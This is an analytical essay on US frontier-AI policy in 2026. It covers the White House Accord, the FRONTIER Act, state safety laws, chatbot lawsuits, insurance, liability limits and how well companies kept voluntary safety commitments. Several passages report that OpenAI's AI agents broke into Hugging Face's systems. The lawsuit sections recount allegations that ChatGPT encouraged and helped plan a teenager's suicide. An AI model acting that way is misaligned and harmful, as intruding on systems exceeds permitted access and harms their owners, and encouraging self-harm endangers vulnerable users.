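Their bill might not have changed much anyway. Warner complained in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that a lot of it was about reporting incidents after they happened.

The House was no quicker to act. Mike Johnson, its Republican speaker, promised on 29 September to keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any bill. When journalists asked Trump that day why he trusted technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said it was "because they're outstanding people."

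### The White House Accord

That same Tuesday, Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch at the White House, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, but Rugaber and colleagues list neither company as a signatory.

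Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the four steps. First, each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, with special attention to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Its controls should also keep models from breaking into other people's systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and gets any faults fixed. Next, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives both reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

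The companies met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates, CNA (2026) reported, citing a White House statement.

| Step in the accord | What the companies agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Controls on models | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
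| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. But most of the dates are deadlines for setting things up, so a company could hire an auditor on 30 December, show it very little and still comply.

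The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it "nonbinding". The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards together. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to.

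The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also asked companies to organise their safety work, with no real penalty for those that didn't. The accord improves on the original version of that programme by requiring an outside check, though the value of that check depends heavily on how independent the auditors are.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), goes further than the accord. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold that California uses, so it would not apply to a start-up that builds a booking app on someone else's model.

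The bill would create a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that this official could license independent organisations to assess how companies manage risk and respond when they find a problem. Companies would have to report incidents and undergo audits. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, its release or the company's internal use of it. A company that refused could face civil or criminal penalties.

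The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is a large step beyond the accord. If a company found something alarming in a model still in development, the government could order it to stop work, a decision the accord leaves to the company.

In June, before introducing the bill, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said this would turn a floor into a ceiling. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that his group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state.

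The July bill was more specific. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and enforce their ordinary laws.

On 19 November, two weeks after the elections, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which means federal law would override only weaker state laws. If the federal law required an audit every two years and Illinois required one every year, Illinois could keep its rule. It may be hard to say which law is weaker if a state requires faster incident reports but less thorough audits. Trahan has not yet released the full text.

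According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

### What the elections changed

In November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. From January they will run the committees, so Cruz will no longer chair the one that handles his AI bill. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported before the vote that industry leaders were preparing for this result. Also in November, representatives from both parties started an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate the causes of serious AI incidents.

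Voters seem to want something done, but it isn't clear what. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, and someone who blames data centres for a high electricity bill may have little interest in whether OpenAI tests its models for help with biological weapons. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 local or state measures against data centres. Legislators could address much of that anger without passing a frontier safety law.

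Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, which would require four Republicans to vote with the Democrats.

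Finding four Republican senators to support a bill looks possible. Kennedy wants a shutdown switch, and Josh Hawley of Missouri has called for mandatory testing before release. Finding 11 who would override a veto by a president of their own party is much harder, so a law before 2029 probably needs Trump's signature.

He has given little indication that he would sign one. In mid-September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology. But he signed an accord that mentions future laws, and he might accept a modest bill if he got something in return.

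His administration has asked most persistently for preemption of state laws. The June draft would have imposed binding federal duties in return for a pause in those laws. The November version keeps the duties but drops most of the pause. This makes the bill better for people who want strict rules and easier to pass in a Democratic House, but it probably makes a veto more likely.

Democrats don't agree among themselves either. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go further than Trahan's audits by banning superintelligent systems and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. House Democrats have also disagreed over whether to create a special panel on AI, because some incoming committee leaders don't want to lose control of the subject.

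Earlier in 2026, two Semafor reporters found it hard to imagine Congress reaching an AI deal that year, and by early December it had not. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought that bipartisan interest could create openings for legislation in the new Congress, but that divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain. It also thought the old Congress might act on chip exports in its last weeks.

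Washington has sometimes acted quickly under divided government. Boston 25 News notes that George W. Bush worked with congressional Democrats during the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and Trump worked with Democrats during the pandemic. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, thought the Senate should return from its election break if AI caused a catastrophe.

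Those examples are less encouraging than they sound, because Congress mainly spent money in both crises. The main law that tightened the rules for banks came in 2010, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in prompted several bills but no law, so it evidently wasn't a big enough shock. A much worse accident could end the stall within weeks, but the resulting law would come too late to prevent that accident.

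### What the companies ask for

Companies have lobbied for federal regulation as well as against it. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in favour of developing AI more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed.

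Trump was suspicious and asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies could reasonably want regulation because a law binding all of them would solve their collective-action problem. A company may also prefer one national law because it would replace stricter or conflicting state laws.

Companies may also call for regulation because they lose nothing by asking. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (April 2026) concluded that AI companies could propose sweeping policies, knowing they were unlikely to become law, and still claim to have warned Washington. That conclusion was easier to defend in April than in December, because once a Democratic House has a bill with audits and an emergency stop, a company that has called for mandatory rules has to decide whether to support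 it.

A company's position on the state-law clause may be the best evidence of what it wants. A federal floor would bind its rivals too, but would leave stricter state laws in place. A company that mainly wants its rivals to be careful should therefore be able to accept a floor, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws has little reason to support it.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, has pushed for a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The association also opposes individual state bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed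 it.

Expecting stricter rules could also make companies volunteer more. The research on pollution found that companies did more when regulation looked more likely. The accord's timing would fit that pattern, because its deadlines of 31 December and 31 January fall just before and just after the new Congress meets, and an industry that wanted to persuade legislators it had the problem under control would choose similar dates. The companies and the White House may also have simply picked the ends of two months.

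### The rules that already bind companies

While Congress has debated, states have imposed legal duties on frontier companies. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Because the leading companies sell their models nationwide, a rule in one large state can affect how they operate everywhere.

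California's SB 53 can make a company's safety promises legally binding. Suppose a company's safety framework promises that outside experts will test each new model before release to see whether it can help people develop biological weapons. In 2024 the company could have skipped the test to launch sooner and suffered only bad publicity. Now it would be breaking the law, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Rivals also have more reason to believe the promise, which may make them less inclined to rush their own releases.

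But each company still decides what its framework promises. If the framework says only that the company will "consider" outside testing, the company can consider it briefly and then launch without doing it. The law may encourage such vague wording, because a precise promise is easier to break. A company can also rewrite its framework if it does so openly. However, the law requires every large developer to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, whatever its framework says.

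The penalty is small for a company of this size. One with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If keeping a promise meant delaying a major release by two months, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine. The law probably works more through embarrassment, the risk of later lawsuits and most managers' reluctance to break the law knowingly.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from their models, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A company can't remove these legal duties by rewriting its own policy. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. The Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe,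 though, so a company that found the rules too burdensome could choose not to offer a model there.

The states may well add to their rules before Congress acts. In November Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. But many of the winning candidates had campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, so the states too may deal with other issues before frontier safety.

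A federal law could leave some companies with fewer duties than they have now if Congress set a low standard and barred the states from going beyond it, as it might for three years under the June draft. People who want strict rules might then be better off if federal legislation stalled.

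## Whether the harm comes back to the company that caused it

Without a federal safety law, an AI company that hurts someone pays mainly through lawsuits, insurance premiums, lost customers and nervous investors. In the invented example of two companies racing to release a model, both finished their safety tests only if each expected to bear more than 40% of the cost of an accident. The share that a real company bears is hard to measure, but events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which harms might bring it to 40% and which leave it far lower.

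### Lawsuits over chatbots and young people

On 26 August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability.

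To prove negligence, the parents must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, they need only show that a defective product caused the harm, even if OpenAI took reasonable care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

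OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Adam broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, and that his parents' complaint quotes his chats selectively.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's order (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. The suits concern GPT-4o (Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*), which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit from the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI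 federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Both decisions were procedural, so they are weak evidence of who will win.

OpenAI's arguments in other cases could matter more than any single verdict. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI because the accused man had used ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT can't be considered a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). By 25 November 2026, the company was asking the court to dismiss the amended suits too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

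In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI says it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If judges decide that a chatbot isn't a product, families will have to prove carelessness, which is harder. If judges also decide that the criminal alone is responsible, victims of AI-assisted crime will rarely recover anything from the developer.

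Families have had more success against Character.AI, a start-up whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In January 2026 the company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not available, so outsiders can't work out what share of the harm the defendants paid for. But the settlement does show that a claim over a small company's product can lead a much richer company to settle too. Google had a licensing deal with Character.AI and had rehired its founders, although it said it never had a role in designing the models.

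### Whether the suits made the products safer

OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products after the first lawsuits. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. In autumn 2025 Character.AI said it would no longer let users under 18 have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

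The order of events does not prove that the suits caused these changes. OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve on the day the Raines filed their suit. Unless it knew the suit was coming, it must have been working on the post already. Character.AI acted about a year after Garcia sued, and by then other families had sued too. California also passed laws in 2025 to make chatbots safer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). A company that tightened its rules that autumn might have been responding to the courts, the legislature, the newspapers or its own staff.

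One detail does suggest that the suits were a cause. When Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors, it described the step as more conservative than its competitors', in a statement that Giella quotes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. A small company facing a wave of claims had more to fear than its larger competitors did. But its app was also especially popular with teenagers, so it had more reason to act even without the suits. Comparing companies that families sued with similar companies that nobody sued, before any new law applied to either group, would provide better evidence.

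Changes made under pressure may not last. Thubron attributes OpenAI's new rules to the Raines' suit but adds that the company relaxed some restrictions on mental-health conversations a month later. It is also unclear how well the new rules worked. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that it alerted nobody.

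### State lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, as Florida had done in June. Seven of the eight are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), although a Republican president has opposed state regulation of AI. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* describes the suits as an attempt to limit AI in the absence of federal rules. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

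The states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is one of the hardest parts of the families' cases. The state can also sue on behalf of thousands of people who would never hire a lawyer.

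But a company can reduce this kind of risk by saying less. The states' evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to use a larger proportion of its computing power for safety research, and they would have had less evidence if OpenAI had never made that pledge. The states also cite OpenAI's own admissions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents. This is one of the few signs that a dangerous experiment could cost a frontier company money in court, but it could also lead companies to publish less about their failures.

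The sums may be modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Similar consumer-protection claims won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America, in litigation that involved 42 attorneys general. That amount would be five to nine days of OpenAI's revenue, depending on which press report of its revenue is right. A court could also order changes to the product, which might matter more to OpenAI than the money.

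### Estimating the share that returns through the courts

One can estimate the share of the harm that a company bears by multiplying three fractions: the proportion of victims who sue, the proportion of lawsuits that end in a win or settlement for the victim, and the proportion of the victim's harm that the payment covers. As a hypothetical example, if one victim in five sues, half of those receive something, and the payments cover 60% of their harm, the company bears only 6% of the total. A company can therefore lose some highly publicised cases and still bear little of the harm it causes.

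Legal fees and bad publicity raise the company's cost. Punitive damages can raise it too. Courts award them on top of compensation when a defendant behaved especially badly, and in a single case they can make the company pay more than the victim lost.

The later a company has to pay for harm it caused, the less that payment costs it today. Federal lawsuits against social media companies were consolidated in 2022 and grew to include thousands of claims, but *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, a legal preview, expected the first trials only in the summer of 2026. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a promise to pay $1 million in four years costs about $683,000 today, and a manager who plans to leave in two years may ignore it entirely.

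### Harms that rarely reach a court

The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI uses technology to block users who ask for copyrighted material, but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, one explanation is that publishers and film studios have lawyers and can easily show what they lost, while a lonely teenager may never complain.

To sue an AI company, people have to know that its model harmed them, be able to prove it, and have lost enough to justify a lawyer's fee. The families of ChatGPT users could often read the conversations afterwards, but most victims of AI have no such record. If a fraudster uses a model to write messages that cheat ten million people out of $5 each, the total loss is $50 million. But nobody will sue over $5, and few of the victims will ever learn that an AI model wrote the message, let alone which one.

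Lawyers can sometimes combine small claims into a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many others in the same position. In October 2026 a mother brought a class action against OpenAI over its alleged collection of children's data. Class actions suit cases in which one company did roughly the same thing to everybody. They are less useful when a harm has many causes and no obvious monetary value. The eight states, for example, complain of damage to critical thinking, which a judge would find much harder to value than a hospital bill.

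Courts can also do little before an accident. If a company releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe and nothing happens, there is usually nobody to compensate. Most reckless companies will be lucky, and their competitors may conclude that the risk was worth taking.

### Insurance

Insurance could make a company pay for a rare risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of facing a $500 million claim, and pays an insurer $6 million a year to cover it. A new safety measure halves that chance. If the insurer cuts the premium to $3 million, the developer saves $3 million a year even if no accident happens. If the premium stays at $6 million, the developer saves nothing, and the insurer would still cover most of the cost of an accident. Insurance therefore encourages caution only if insurers can tell careful companies from careless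 ones.

Frontier AI is difficult to insure. Insurers have few serious AI incidents to study, compared with millions of past car collisions, and each new model may fail in new ways. A flaw in one popular model could also cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas insurers normally rely on most customers not making claims in the same year. In 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) still described commercial insurance against AI catastrophes as something that might become available.

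When insurers refuse to cover AI, whoever is liable bears the cost of the harm. A rich developer therefore pays for a larger share of the harm it causes. A hospital that uses the developer's model has a reason to ask the developer for a guarantee, which might move some of the cost back to the company best able to prevent the harm. But if neither can afford to pay, the patients bear the loss.

### Customers and investors

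Customers who want to punish a company can do it faster than a court can. Two years after Garcia's suit, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it still had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Some users may have left, and many who stayed may never have heard of the case, but the app kept a large audience despite the bad publicity.

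OpenAI's revenue also appears to have grown after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. In late September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. That would be a rise of about 75% in under seven weeks, which is so fast that the two reports may have measured different things. Both figures date from after the attack, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison, and neither shows how much OpenAI would have earned without the attack. They make it very unlikely that customers left in large numbers, but growth this fast could easily hide a smaller loss.

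Business buyers have a stronger interest in safety than app users do. Fortune's reporting on Anthropic suggests that some will pay for it, though mainly for safety that protects them.

Some customers may prefer fewer safeguards. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the limits Anthropic puts on the use of its models. The Pentagon may have had reasonable objections to a supplier deciding what the armed forces can do. But if a large customer moves to a developer with looser limits, the stricter developer loses that revenue on top of what it spent building the safeguard. This reverses the usual argument, in which a company is harmed by lacking safeguards. The dispute was about permitted uses, so it gives little reason to think the Pentagon would object to careful testing or better-protected model weights.

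Investors could punish a company by selling its shares. Economists look for this with event studies, which compare the change in a company's share price after a piece of news with the change expected from the rest of the market. They can't easily do this for OpenAI's July attack, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time. At Google or Meta, one chatbot may be too small a part of the business for an incident with it to move the share price visibly.

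OpenAI's fundraising is a cruder measure of whether the attack hurt the company. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Seeking that valuation doesn't mean investors will accept it, but OpenAI evidently didn't expect the attack to put them off. Investors may even have taken the attack as proof of how capable the agents were.

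### The limit that solvency sets

Even a perfect court system could not make a company pay the full cost of the largest disasters, because the company would run out of money. A company worth $1.4 trillion that caused $10 trillion of harm would bear only 14% of the cost if it lost everything. Friedman calls this the judgment-proof problem, after the legal term for someone who can't pay the damages they owe. He cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The same company could in theory pay for Katrina's damage eleven times over, but it could pay less than 9% of the pandemic's cost.

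The victims would get even less than these figures suggest. A valuation is investors' estimate of what a company's future profits are worth, and much of that value would vanish on the day of a catastrophe. The prospect of shareholders losing it might still make the company careful, but the lost value would not be available to compensate the victims.

A company can't lose more than it is worth, and this limit weakens some safety incentives more than others. Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost is $100 billion to society and $14 billion to the company.

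- If the company halves the chance of the disaster, society gains $50 billion and the company gains $7 billion.
- If the company instead halves the damage, to $5 trillion, society again gains $50 billion. The company gains nothing, because a $5 trillion disaster would still bankrupt it.

A company guided only by money would therefore invest too little in preventing a catastrophe and nothing in making one less severe, unless it could reduce the damage to less than the company's own value. It could neglect emergency shutdown systems, warnings to the authorities and plans for containing a runaway model.

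Character.AI shows the same limit at a much smaller scale. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that its founders left for Google in September 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, and that Garcia sued weeks later. When the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. Kentucky and Pennsylvania had sued it earlier that year, CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Any money they win will probably have to come from the company's remaining assets, which other creditors want too.

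The company blamed its failure on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so the suits may well have contributed. But it had also struggled to earn money, so we can't tell from the bankruptcy how much of the harm to its users came back to the company.

Insolvency can also cause new harm, since a company about to close has little reputation left to protect. Character.AI planned to auction its platform on 1 December, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of these users had written about suicide and self-harm. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that Character.AI had disclosed only one bidder, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose its offer. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked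 the bankruptcy court to protect the data.

### Making companies pay for each other's disasters

Friedman proposes to raise the limit by making frontier companies share liability. Under his scheme, called shared residual liability, a company that caused a catastrophe would pay first, and the other frontier companies would cover whatever it couldn't. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula based on factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American states already use a similar arrangement for insurance companies. When an insurer goes bankrupt, the industry's guaranty funds pay its policyholders.

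Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes $1.6 trillion of harm. Today it could pay for at most 62.5% of the harm, and the victims would bear the other $600 billion. Under Friedman's scheme, its competitors would pay that $600 billion in proportion to their risk scores. Three competitors with scores of 50, 30 and 20 would pay $300 billion, $180 billion and $120 billion, so the industry would bear the full cost.

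The careless company's share would still be 62.5%, so it would have no more reason of its own to be careful than before. The scheme depends on its competitors, who would now have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake in how it behaves. Friedman expects them to demand outside audits, agree on common practices and give each other useful safety tools. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer better cover to members that took more precautions. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators had a reason to care about the worst plant in the country because they shared a reputation. Friedman's scheme would give AI companies a financial reason to care about the least careful company among them.

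A company might take more risks if its competitors will help pay for the harm. Friedman's simplest solution is that competitors should pay only once the responsible company has nothing left. But he notes that the failed company might be the one best able to prevent the next disaster, and that less scrupulous buyers could acquire its staff and technology. The law could instead make competitors pay for harm above a fixed sum, and treat their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay. He also points out that companies already take risks at the public's expense, since the public bears whatever they can't pay. Under his scheme, those losses would at least fall on competitors, who understand the technology and can object.

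Other problems are harder to avoid. A careful company could go bankrupt because of a disaster it did nothing to cause. The suggested formula measures a company's size better than its care, so a large company that tests thoroughly might owe more than a small reckless one. Competitors would also need to see each other's secrets to judge the risk, and regular safety meetings could lead to price-fixing. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove the doubt.

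If all the frontier companies together were worth $6 trillion, the scheme could make them pay for no more than 60% of a $10 trillion disaster. It also works only if courts hold the first company liable. If judges accept that a developer isn't responsible for what criminals do with its model, there will be no unpaid damages for the other companies to share. Creating the scheme would require a new law, so it can't replace regulation in a country whose legislature won't act.

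### Which harms come back

The estimates below are rough judgements, and the second is especially uncertain because so much depends on what judges decide.

| Kind of harm | Likely returned share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that paying customers notice | More than half | Customers can leave or demand repairs |
| Serious injury to a user whose chats survive | Perhaps 5% to 50% | Families can sue, but many won't, and courts may not treat a chatbot as a product |
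| Small losses spread over millions of people | Less than 5% | Few victims know the cause or have reason to sue |
| Crimes that someone commits with the help of a model | Less than 5%, if OpenAI's defence succeeds | Victims often can't identify the model, and courts may blame only the criminal |
| A $10 trillion disaster caused by a $1.4 trillion company | At most 14% | The company runs out of money |

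The share of harm that comes back to the company is likely to exceed the 40% threshold from the example of the two racing companies only for the first kind of harm. A low share gives companies a weak financial reason to be careful, but it doesn't prove that they will be careless, because the threshold came from invented earnings and would be lower if being first mattered less.

The last row includes only financial losses, so it leaves out the fear of death, which is partly why Rohin Shah is optimistic about avoiding extinction. Companies therefore have the least incentive to prevent crimes against strangers and disasters that their leaders would survive. A company that spends heavily on preventing those probably does so because its leaders or staff care, because it has promised to, or because it expects a law.

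## Whether companies keep safety promises that have become costly

A safety promise can lead a company to take precautions even when it would bear little of the harm, but only if the company keeps the promise when doing so becomes expensive. AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023. Researchers have checked whether companies kept some of them, and company documents show how others have changed.

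### What companies did after promising the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models can do. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no way to check whether companies kept them.

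Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check so far in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

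The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Scores varied just as much between promises.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
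|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI's abilities and limits | 0 of 16 |

Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly don't build their own models, so they have few weights to protect.

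A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have acted and still received one. The companies had not promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves. The 53% is therefore better read as the share of promises that outsiders could confirm than as the share that companies kept. Still, Wang and colleagues point out that for each indicator on weight security, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have done so too.

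The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies would do that anyway to advertise them. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group, unlike King and Lenox, who could compare chemical companies inside Responsible Care with companies outside it. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, a company could score 100% even if its promise didn't change what it did.

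Some of the scores are generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

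### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks, which is easier to check. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not published a framework, although Mistral and Z.ai had promised one at Seoul more than two years earlier.

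Publishing a framework is easier than following a strict one, and the reviewers found that the published frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. They rarely define danger with numbers. For example, OpenAI's framework sets one of its thresholds at "meaningful" help for a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed that threshold. A threshold such as "doubles the proportion of novices who succeed" would be harder to dispute, though harder to measure.

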